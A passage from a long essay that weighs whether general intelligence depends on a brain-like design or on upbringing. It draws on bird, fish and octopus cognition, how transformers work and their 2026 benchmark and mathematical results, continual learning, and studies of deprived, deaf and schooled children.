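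Both can be right, because García-Moreno mainly describes cells and how they develop, while Tosches describes the finished circuits. The bird evidence counts against any version of the brain-only claim that requires six layers or the particular excitatory cells of the neocortex, at least for intelligence at the level of a raven. A version that requires only a circuit for receiving, combining and sending signals still fits the evidence, but that requirement is so loose that an automatic door meets it with a sensor, a controller and a motor. The real circuits have more in common than that, including their inhibitory cells, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues warn that the three-step picture oversimplifies them. In birds, another region also does much of the combining, and they think it has no direct developmental counterpart in the standard cortical circuit.

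Birds and mammals may have similar brain circuits because those were the easiest to evolve from a shared starting point, which weakens the argument that few designs work. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately but are both modified forelimbs because the common ancestor had forelimbs. Birds and mammals likewise both started with a pallium, a thalamus and the same kinds of inhibitory neuron.

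### Fish and octopuses

Animals more distantly related to us are a better test, though the evidence about their abilities is thinner. Some wrasses, a family of reef fish, carry shellfish to a rock or coral and smash them open on it. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024) note in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* that some captive wrasses do the same with food pellets too large to swallow, so the behaviour is not completely fixed. One of the species they examined, *Choerodon anchorago*, has a brain weighing about a third of a gram.

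In mammals and birds, tool users tend to have an unusually large share of their neurons in the front part of the brain. Estienne and colleagues found that wrasses don't have a significantly larger share of their brain cells there than other fish. Wrasses do have thick bundles of fibres connecting the pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure on the underside of the brain that mammals and birds lack. This wiring may be another way to build a brain that can use tools. But nobody knows much about what the lobe does, and cichlids have the same bundles, although no one has reported tool use in them.

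Octopuses and cuttlefish are far more distant from us, as their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. They have no pallium. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring. The parts of the central brain that control movement lack the orderly map of the body that mammals have. Even so, octopuses unscrew jar lids, solve puzzles, escape from tanks and carry shells as shields.

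Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) gave cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. The cuttlefish could have a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. Each animal's longest wait was between 50 and 130 seconds, and the ones that waited longest also learned faster in a separate task. When they could see the shrimp but never get it, they didn't wait.

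These results show that learning, self-control and flexible problem-solving can evolve without anything resembling a vertebrate forebrain, but not that an octopus matches a raven across a comparable range of tasks. An octopus's brain is also made of living neurons, so it is not evidence against Kelly's claim that human-like thought needs living tissue.

### Tests made for people

Barton and Barrett object to the idea that animals have converged on general intelligence. They argue that the concepts come from human psychology, by way of early AI research, so researchers look for human abilities in other species and find less of them. People call crows "feathered apes", for example, but don't judge humans by how much they resemble crows. Barton and Barrett also reject the assumption that researchers can correct for differences in bodies and senses and then measure the intelligence that is left.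 They think nothing separate is left, because animals think with the systems they use to sense and move.

One example is a test for human babies in which an experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in one place, then hides it in another while the baby watches. Young babies often still reach for the first place, and psychologists have taken this as a sign that they lack a stable idea of the object. But a baby who fails can pass after the experimenter puts weights on its arms or stands it up, which is hard to explain if the test measures only the baby's idea of the object.

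This objection doesn't invalidate the individual results. General intelligence, as defined at the start, depends on what a learner can learn and do, so Betty's hook counts whatever was going on inside her. The objection is stronger against inferring general intelligence from a handful of successes, because researchers choose most of the tasks for their interest to people. The raven tests, for example, began as primate tests. Apes would do poorly on tests designed around chickadees, which keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds.

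Barton and Barrett also quote the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says that minds are less "portable" than people suppose and depend on a particular physical and biological basis. That would partly support the brain-only claim. But Barton and Barrett's examples show only that bodies affect how animals solve problems, not that a learner with a different body could never solve the same ones.

In an older dispute, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that the evidence for any differences in intelligence among nonhuman vertebrates was too weak, after allowing for differences in senses, movement and the like. If they do not differ, we should expect ravens to match apes, and the match is little evidence for the merits of the bird pallium, because a fish would do as well. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites experiments by M. E. Bitterman that suggest they do differ. Bitterman kept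 switching which of two choices earned a reward. Rats adapted faster with each switch, but fish did not improve however much training they had. Macphail would reply that the task may have suited rats better, which is also the kind of problem Barton and Barrett have in mind.

### No second species like us

No other species has reached the human range of abilities, and neither have apes raised by people. Comparing birds with apes can therefore show that an ape-like range of skills doesn't need a neocortex, but not that a bird's brain plan could support physics or law. Having more neurons is evidently not enough for human abilities, since Werbos and Wack give pilot whales about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, against 16 billion in humans.

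However, the absence of a bird with human abilities is weak evidence against the bird brain's plan, because birds have to be light enough to fly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and weighs roughly 1.4 kilograms. If its neurons were packed twice as densely, as in a songbird, it would still weigh about 700 grams, more than half the weight of a whole raven.

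## Do current AI systems show that another design is enough?

Crows, wrasses and octopuses all have living neurons, so they can only show how much a brain's layout can vary. Large language models are a harder test of the brain-only claim, because they run on silicon and their designers mostly wanted fast training. Most are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translating between languages.

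### How a transformer works

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in its vocabulary, it stores a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. If the text so far is "Betty could not lift the bucket because it was too", the program looks up the vector for each token and takes account of the token's position.

The next step, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each vector. The program multiplies every vector by three tables of learned numbers to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. To update the vector for "it", the program multiplies the query of "it" by the key of each token so far, number by number, then adds up the products and rescales the sum to get a relevance score. Suppose "bucket" scores 3, "Betty" scores 1 and "it" itself scores 0, ignoring the other tokens. The program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the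 power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each by their total to get weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. It then adds the three values to the vector for "it" in those proportions, so that vector now contains a lot of information about the bucket.

A transformer makes many such comparisons side by side, each with its own tables, and then passes each token's vector through a small neural network. Together these steps make one layer, and large models have dozens. The program uses the last layer's vector for "too" to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one token, perhaps "heavy", adds it to the text and runs again.

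The learned numbers, or weights, start random. During pretraining the program predicts each next token in real text, and its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right token. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3, and 60% gives 0.5. Backpropagation then calculates, from the last layer to the first, how much a tiny change in each weight would change the error. Each weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Pretraining covers trillions of words, which would take a person tens of thousands of lifetimes to read, as the computer scientist Christopher Kanan says in the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*. Developers then improve the model with demonstrations and graded practice, after which they normally leave the weights fixed.

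### How it differs from a cortex

When one area of the cortex sends signals to another, it usually gets signals back. In a transformer, signals only go up through the layers, so results from a higher layer can't reach a lower one until the model has produced a token, which then enters at the bottom layer. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering therefore gets a kind of feedback loop through its own text.

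The learning rules also differ. Backpropagation calculates exactly how much each weight contributed to an error that appears many layers later. A synapse in the brain changes mainly in response to the activity of the two cells it joins, and to chemicals such as dopamine that reach many synapses at once. Nobody has found exact backpropagation in a brain, though Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues argue in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that feedback connections could let the cortex approximate it.

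A transformer's long-term memory is in its weights, and its short-term memory is the context, the text it is working on. The context can often hold hundreds of thousands of tokens word for word. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, but the hippocampus stores new events within moments, and some of them leave lasting changes in the cortex. An ordinary transformer has no such transfer from short-term to long-term memory, so when the context is cleared, it loses anything that was only there.

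The brain uses 20 watts by the usual estimate, twice Cannell's figure. One data-centre graphics chip can draw 700 watts, and a large model needs several, although these chips serve many users at once.

### What the models could do by late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues launched in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In testing before its release, the same model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

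Solving open problems is good evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks, because the training data can't contain the answers. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies a limit on how well any fast program can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

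*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that in November Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, OpenAI released an AI solution to a problem that *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) counts among the two big open problems in optimisation. The solution is an efficient method for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

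Professionals still did better on most of the freelance projects, and nearly all of this work happens on a screen. But no single person has this range. Anyone who claims that general intelligence needs living tissue has to set the standard above what most people can do, or name something people can learn and these systems can't.

### Games without instructions

Until recently, unfamiliar games were a good candidate. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. For comparison, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they took on each level.

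Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were very low. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly worked out what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Part of the trouble was memory, because the official test software discarded a model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official conditions. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair.

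By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When it kept its reasoning and ran at its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. Faisal reports notes-only scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

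This gap did call for a change of design, since how a system keeps its memory between moves is part of its design. But the change was to save some text, which is far from copying a hippocampus. The rest of the gain came with newer models, and OpenAI discloses too little for outsiders to tell how much of it was due to architecture and how much to training.

In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open model to build an agent that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. The agent tested ideas about the rules in short bursts of moves. It wrote the confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable bits of program into files it could consult later. The run took nine hours on one graphics card, a type that draws up to about 600 watts, or thirty times the brain's power.

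ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often doesn't. A company could also give its models a lot of practice on similar games, and under Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence, the score would then be weaker evidence of intelligence. The foundation's next test will require new ideas, although the construction Moshkovitz described already seems to be a new idea.

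These scores also weaken an argument from earlier in the year. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks struggle to recombine familiar parts in new ways, and that neither scale nor more data will fix this. Part of their evidence was that models kept struggling with Chollet's earlier puzzles, and that models good at competition mathematics failed to chain two primary-school problems. GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8% on the second generation of those puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. Eponon and colleagues are still right, as a matter of logic, that nothing in the architecture guarantees that a network able to represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". But general intelligence requires only that a learner can do such things, not that its architecture guarantees them.

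### Learning that lasts

Learning a game from notes is different from getting permanently better at games. Continual learning means learning from experience during use without losing earlier skills. A model with fixed weights can do this only through its context and files.

Letting the weights change during use causes catastrophic forgetting. If a network learns French and then trains only on Portuguese, backpropagation reduces its errors in Portuguese by changing weights that its French also depended on, and nothing in the procedure protects the French. To reduce this forgetting, engineers can mix old examples in with the new ones, which resembles how the hippocampus replays past events during sleep. AI companies get a similar result more slowly by releasing new models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November.

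Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks this is backwards. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complicated than any learner, so every learner's picture of it is rough and needs constant correction. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backpropagation.

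The published evidence for that method concerns a related problem, in which networks lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), including Sutton, trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on each new task fell from about 89% early on to about 77% by the two-thousandth, roughly the level of a network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to new random weights. This small change to the learning algorithm doesn't require a brain's layout. But a network that can still learn may forget what it learned before, so the cure for forgetting still has to be demonstrated separately at the scale of a large language model.

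Frieder's agent shows how far a system can get without such a cure. Files work well for facts, rules and programs, but less well for skills that are hard to write down. With a perfect notebook, a person who couldn't form new memories could follow a recipe but probably couldn't learn the violin. For a job that lasts months, either better notes or changing weights might be enough, but as of 2026 it isn't known which.

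### Sutton's experience and LeCun's worlds

Sutton's other objection is about where knowledge comes from. In a July 2026 speech reported by the Chinese journalist 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父*, he argued that language models have no goals or rewards of their own, that good human data is running out, and that training on such data cannot produce new knowledge. But the proofs of October and November are new knowledge. Sutton could fairly reply that developers now also train their models by reinforcement learning, the kind of learning he recommends, with rewards for solving problems. In that case, the models needed a different kind of training, which developers could add to the existing architecture.

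In an interview with 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, Sutton goes further and proposes rewarding a machine for its own progress in learning. It would then behave like a baby that plays with a toy until it stops learning from it and then moves on. His proposed architecture, OaK, would set itself problems. For each feature of its situation that matters, it would learn a skill for bringing that feature about, and then learn what each skill leads to, so that it could plan in large steps. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton admits nobody can build OaK yet.

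Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton has started a company, Oak Lab, with Javed to pursue this kind of learning, because he considers current methods "weak and inefficient". The goal is a machine that learns continually on about 20 watts. Sutton wants more brain-like hardware, in which data stays in place instead of moving between memory and processor. But he also tells AI researchers to look for general principles and ignore the particular contents of human minds. He is therefore proposing a different design, in which only the hardware has to be much like a brain.

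Yann LeCun's main criticism of language models is that they lack a good world model, an internal way to predict what will happen next, especially after an action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system that learns largely from video and predicts an abstract summary of the next scene, because predicting every pixel would waste effort on details such as how leaves move in the wind.

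In talks from 2023, LeCun also argued that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and the model can't recover, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for a thousand tokens and less than one in twenty thousand for ten thousand. The arithmetic is right, but errors don't have to accumulate in this way because models can now detect and correct mistakes, without which long proofs would be almost impossible.

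On ARC-AGI-3, models have also begun to build world models, at least of simple worlds. GPT-6 Astra recorded the state of each game in a compact notation it had made up. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote one for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. LeCun's method has produced a result in physical skill, which is a harder test. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had no data from. But this model is itself built from transformers. So far, LeCun's approach differs most in what the network has to predict and from which data, and both belong more to its training than to its architecture.

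### Are neural networks already brain-like?

Someone who counts every neural network as brain-like can accept all these results and keep the brain-only claim. Some evidence supports a real likeness. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) built a network for recognising objects in pictures, then showed the same pictures to the network and to monkeys. Activity in the network's top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of the monkeys' brains, although nobody had designed the network to match those responses.

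Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with language in *The neural architecture of language*. They gave 43 language models the same sentences that people had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. They fitted a formula to predict the brain activity from the numbers inside each model, and tested it on recordings they had held back. In some of the data, the best transformers predicted nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to predict. Models that were better at guessing the next word also matched the brain activity better.

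Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found the match between language models and the brain less impressive. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment later, so if the test recordings come from between the training ones, a formula can predict them without any information about language. Under those conditions, a simple measure of closeness in time did better than the language models. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that untrained transformers matched the brain fairly well, but Feghhi and colleagues could explain this by sentence length and each word's position in the sentence.

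Even a close match between a transformer and a brain would show that they represent similar information, not that they are organised in the same way. When both process a sentence about a dog, both will carry information about dogs, and a formula can often translate one system's activity into the other's. If the match improves as a model gets better at predicting text, much of it must come from training. That may support the claim that teaching a learner is harder than designing one, but it doesn't show that the learner had to be built like a brain.

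A definition of "brain-like" that includes transformers cannot require two-way connections between areas, the brain's own learning rule, or lasting learning during use. It can require only the loose resemblance that Scott Alexander had in mind. Even a spam filter that adjusts a weight for each word would fit that definition, so the claim that only brain-like designs work would give a builder almost no guidance.

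The loose version of the claim still excludes programs with no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents one, AlexNot, which searches for short programs that explain a puzzle. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, far below the best language models, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. These scores give the loose version some support. But Case and Danger took part of AlexNot's design from global workspace theory, a theory of the human mind, so a generous enough judge could call that brain-like too.

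## What becomes of a human brain without upbringing or schooling?

All human brains grow to much the same plan, so researchers can test the education claim by comparing people with very different childhoods. This comes close to varying a learner's training while keeping its design fixed. But a childhood supplies the food, safety and human contact that a growing brain needs, as well as particular skills such as grammar and counting, and it might also improve reasoning in general, including on problems that nobody has taught. So a child who scores badly after years of hunger and neglect may have missed important lessons, or may have a brain that didn't grow properly.

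### Children found in isolation

In November 1970, welfare officials in Los Angeles found a thirteen-year-old girl whose father had kept her in a bedroom since she was a toddler. He tied her to a child's toilet for much of the day and beat her when she made noise. Researchers called her Genie. Over the next few years she learned many words and did well on some spatial puzzles, but she never mastered English grammar.

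Genie's case proves little about teaching, because she had been malnourished and beaten as well as isolated. A doctor had also suspected when she was an infant that she was intellectually disabled, and the researchers who later studied her disagreed about whether he was right. A similar doubt applies to children found living wild, since their parents may have abandoned them because of a disability.

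Such cases also differ a lot. The sociologist Kingsley Davis described two American girls found in 1938 at about the age of six, both hidden away because their mothers were unmarried. Anna never caught up and died at ten. Isabelle had lived in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and couldn't speak. Isabelle couldn't speak either when she was found, but Davis considered her normal for her age after she had about two years of intensive teaching. Her mother's company, the teaching or the brain she was born with may have made the difference.

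In his 2017 essay arguing that no intelligence is general, Chollet wrote that children who grow up outside human culture "don't develop any human intelligence" and can't acquire language later. Isabelle's recovery suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for a child who had one companion.

### The Bucharest trial

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, avoids most of these problems. Researchers screened 187 children in the city's six institutions for young abandoned children and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes. They assigned the remaining 136 to two groups by drawing numbers from a hat. Half went to foster families, which the researchers had to recruit and pay because Bucharest had almost no foster care. The other half got the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. The fostered children were about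 22 months old on average when they were placed. Because the assignment was random, any earlier damage should be about equally common in both groups.

The researchers also tested local children who had always lived with their own parents. The average scores were:

| | 42 months | 54 months | 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual care** | 77 | 73 | 65 |
| **Foster care** | 86 | 81 | 73 |
| **Never in an institution** | 103 | 109 | 95 |

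The researchers used different tests as the children grew, and the test at 42 months measured general development rather than IQ. The figures can therefore be compared within a column but not across a row.

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) found that the foster group was nine points ahead of the usual-care group at 18. The margin of error is about eight points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from about one point to about 17. But the foster group was also ahead at earlier ages. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* pooled nearly twenty years of results and found no sign that the benefits faded as the children got older. It also reports that all but 13 of the usual-care children had moved to families by 18. The trial therefore mostly compares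 getting a family early with getting one later, and probably understates the effect of never having one.

The 26-point gap between children who had ever lived in an institution and those who hadn't is much larger, but the children were not abandoned at random. For example, the abandoned children had weighed over half a kilogram less at birth, and their mothers may have had worse care in pregnancy. The institutions probably don't account for the whole gap.

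Earlier foster placement seemed to help. At 54 months, children placed before age two had an average IQ of about 86, while those placed after two and a half averaged 71.5, no better than the usual-care group. By 18 the pattern was weaker. Each month of delay was associated with a score about 0.8 points lower, and age at placement explained only 6% of the variation. The researchers did not randomly assign the age at placement, so children placed later may have differed in other ways.

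The researchers intended the foster programme to improve the relationship between child and carer, not to raise IQ. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of early care could statistically account for about half of the gain in IQ, while differences in height, weight and head size did not account for it. Better food or schools may also have contributed, since the children's care, food and schooling all changed at once. So upbringing raised these children's scores, but it may have done so mainly through affection and security rather than through lessons.

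It's also unclear whether the foster children became better at reasoning. They did significantly better on verbal questions and simple timed tasks, but not on visual puzzles or working memory (holding information in mind while using it). The comparison included 95 people, so this isn't strong evidence that foster care had no effect on those two skills. The foster group's lead in working memory was 7.9 points, slightly more than its lead on the timed tasks, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

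A study of Romanian orphans adopted in Britain gives more reason to hope for recovery. According to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, the 165 children had spent 1 to 43 months in extreme deprivation, with an average of 12.5 months. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) found that IQs below 80 were common at ages six and eleven among those deprived for more than six months, but by early adulthood were no more common than among adoptees born in Britain. However, Nuria Mackes and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees as adults and found that their brains were about 8.6% smaller than those of British adoptees. Longer deprivation was associated with smaller brains. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* notes that the differences in brain structure partly explain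 the adoptees' lower IQs.

It is hard to use deprivation to compare training with design, because a brain, unlike a computer's hardware, is still growing while it learns. If neglect in an orphanage stunts that growth, it changes the learner as well as the training, and some of the lost IQ points should be attributed to design rather than training.

### Growing up without a language

Deaf children of hearing parents provide a cleaner comparison. Many have loving families and enough to eat, but they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs, so language is the main thing they lack.

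Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) compared two groups of deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language (ASL) at similar ages in later childhood. One group had been born hearing and spoke English before they lost their hearing, while the other had been born deaf and had learned hardly any language before ASL. After decades of signing, the first group was good at ASL grammar and the second was poor at it. Since both groups had started ASL late, having learned some language in early childhood mattered much more than the late start.

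However, people with poor grammar can still reason well. Jeffery Braden pooled many IQ studies in *Deafness, Deprivation, and IQ* (1994) and found that deaf people scored, on average, close to hearing people on non-verbal tests. Most of the deaf people had some schooling and some language, so the studies don't show the effects of complete deprivation, but they do suggest that delayed language leaves a lot of reasoning ability intact.

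Reasoning about other people's beliefs seems to be more vulnerable. In the standard false-belief task, a character puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and someone else moves the ball to a box. Children must say where the character will look for it. Most pass at around four, when they realise that the character will act on a belief that is now false. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews studies in which deaf children with delayed language were also late to pass. The tasks used as few words as possible, so the children were probably not just misunderstanding the questions.

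Nicaragua gave researchers an unusual chance to test adults. Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until a school for special education in Managua expanded in the late 1970s and its pupils began to invent one. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* defines the first cohort as pupils who arrived before 1986 and the second as those who arrived between 1986 and 1990. In both cohorts, the signers it studied had joined the school at about age four on average, but the later arrivals learned a richer language because the earlier ones had already been developing it.

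Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave both cohorts a false-belief task told in pictures. Most of the first cohort, by then in their twenties, did badly, while the younger signers did well. When retested about two years later, the first cohort did better and used more signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking. They had evidently kept the capacity to learn this into their twenties. They seem to have lacked a particular skill, or the words and conversations that teach it, more than a general power of reasoning.

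*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) describes tests of four deaf Nicaraguan adults who had even less language. They had never joined the signing community and communicated with their families through gestures they had made up, called homesign. They could tell what an experimenter on the other side of a picture was seeing, and did as well as the comparison groups on two harder visual tasks. But they failed the false-belief tasks, despite having watched other people all their lives.

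Lack of schooling doesn't explain this very well, because hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling did better than the homesigners, though not all of them passed. Language is the more likely explanation, but four people is a very small sample. The homesigners also got on easily with other people and had none of the social difficulties typical of autism, so they didn't lack an interest in other minds.

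Not all the evidence shows a benefit from early language. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) describes a study in which the age when deaf young adults had learned to sign did not predict their success on harder tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. But the tasks were probably presented in writing, so some participants may have done badly because they were poor readers.

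The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers, not even "one". Michael Frank and colleagues (2008) laid out a row of objects and asked Pirahã adults to put down the same number of another object. The adults were nearly always right when they could pair the objects off, but they gave rough estimates when the researchers hid the first row. The Pirahã can therefore tell whether two sets match exactly, but without number words they have trouble remembering how many objects there were.

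Living among people who count isn't enough to teach someone to count, either. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) found that Nicaraguan homesigners, who used money every day, often held up the wrong number of fingers for sets of more than three. Counting is one of the mental tools that seem like part of human intelligence to anyone who learned them early. Food and affection don't teach it, and it's hard to invent alone, but most children learn it in a couple of years.

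### What a year of school adds

School gives much larger samples, but children who do well on tests also tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined results for more than 600,000 people from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

- Some studies compared people who had scored equally well as children but later got different amounts of education. Each extra year went with 1.2 more IQ points.
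- Others used changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different districts, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in where they lived. Studies of this kind gave 2.1 points a year on average.
- A third group used birthday rules. Two children born a few days apart can end up in different school years if the cutoff falls between them. These studies gave 5.2 points a year.

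The birthday studies found the largest effect but are the weakest evidence about adults, because they tested children aged about ten and none checked whether the gains lasted. The gains were also larger on tests of material that schools teach, such as arithmetic, than on other tests (6.2 points against 3.8). The studies of changes in the law are better evidence for a lasting effect, since people who had to stay in school longer still seemed to benefit at around seventy.

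The studies of later education are the weakest. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) points out that a childhood test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose two children both score 110, but one of them was having a bad day. That child is more likely to go to university and to score higher later, and the difference will look like an effect of university. After allowing for this, the paper finds a smaller effect of higher education on intelligence and questions whether there is any.

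Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study that tests whether the gains from each year of school add up, and they expect later years to add less. If every year did add two points, twelve years would add 24, nearly as much as the gap between the Romanian children who had lived in institutions and those who hadn't. Nearly everyone in these studies of schooling also went to school for several years, so the results show the effect of an extra year rather than the effect of having no schooling.

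A higher test score doesn't necessarily mean better general reasoning. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots who took ten different mental tests at about seventy, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at eleven. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common *g*. If schooling raised *g*, it should have raised all ten scores, especially those most closely tied to *g*. The results fitted better if schooling raised scores on seven of the tests separately, especially memory for a story, without raising *g*. Schooling had no detectable direct link with the other three tests, which all involved holding numbers, letters or positions in mind.

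The study covers only one group of people, and the rival models also fitted the data well, though less well. The result also matters less for general intelligence as defined at the start than it might seem, because someone who gets better at seven of ten very different tasks performs well across a wider range, whether or not statistical analysis finds a single cause. But that definition also includes the ability to learn unfamiliar things, and the study didn't measure how fast the better-educated people learned something new.

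Schooling also leaves little visible trace in the brain. Britain raised its school leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (Judd and Kievit, 2025) compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff. It found no difference in the brain's size, the thickness or area of its cortex, or its main bundles of fibres. Only about a tenth of the sample would have left school at 15 without the change, so the study could have missed a small effect. Still, an extra year of school evidently affects brain structure far less than growing up in a Romanian orphanage does. It presumably changes connections too fine for a scanner to detect, much as training a transformer changes its weights but not its architecture.

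### Knowledge that nobody works out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further than the schooling studies, arguing in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that much of what looks like individual intelligence comes from accumulated culture. People inherit tools, recipes and ways of thinking that no one person could have invented, often without knowing why they work.

Henrich's favourite evidence is the fate of explorers who had to survive without local knowledge. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern. Later the explorers gathered and ate large amounts of nardoo themselves, but Burke and Wills grew weaker and died, probably because the plant destroys vitamin B1 unless the cook prepares it correctly. Their companion John King went to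 live with the Yandruwandha and survived. The explorers' adult human brains and European education did not help them work out how to prepare nardoo safely in time.

Henrich also cites a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues that compared toddlers with apes. At two and a half, children were about as good as chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. If that gap explains the human advantage, the most important part of a human's design is a talent for being taught.

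Group size matters too. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2013) asked students to copy a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software and then write advice for the next student. Over ten rounds, students who could learn from five predecessors got much better, while those with only one did not. They all had the same kind of brain and about the same amount of time, so the improvement came from the advice.

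This is good evidence that people depend on knowledge they did not produce themselves, and it supports Hanson's view that culture explains much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. It is weaker evidence that teaching is hard, because a Yandruwandha child could learn the nardoo recipe from a parent even though cultures may have needed centuries to develop it. Chimpanzees rarely learn solutions by watching, so whatever makes people good at learning this way is part of the learner.

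### Does deprivation measure what culture supplies?

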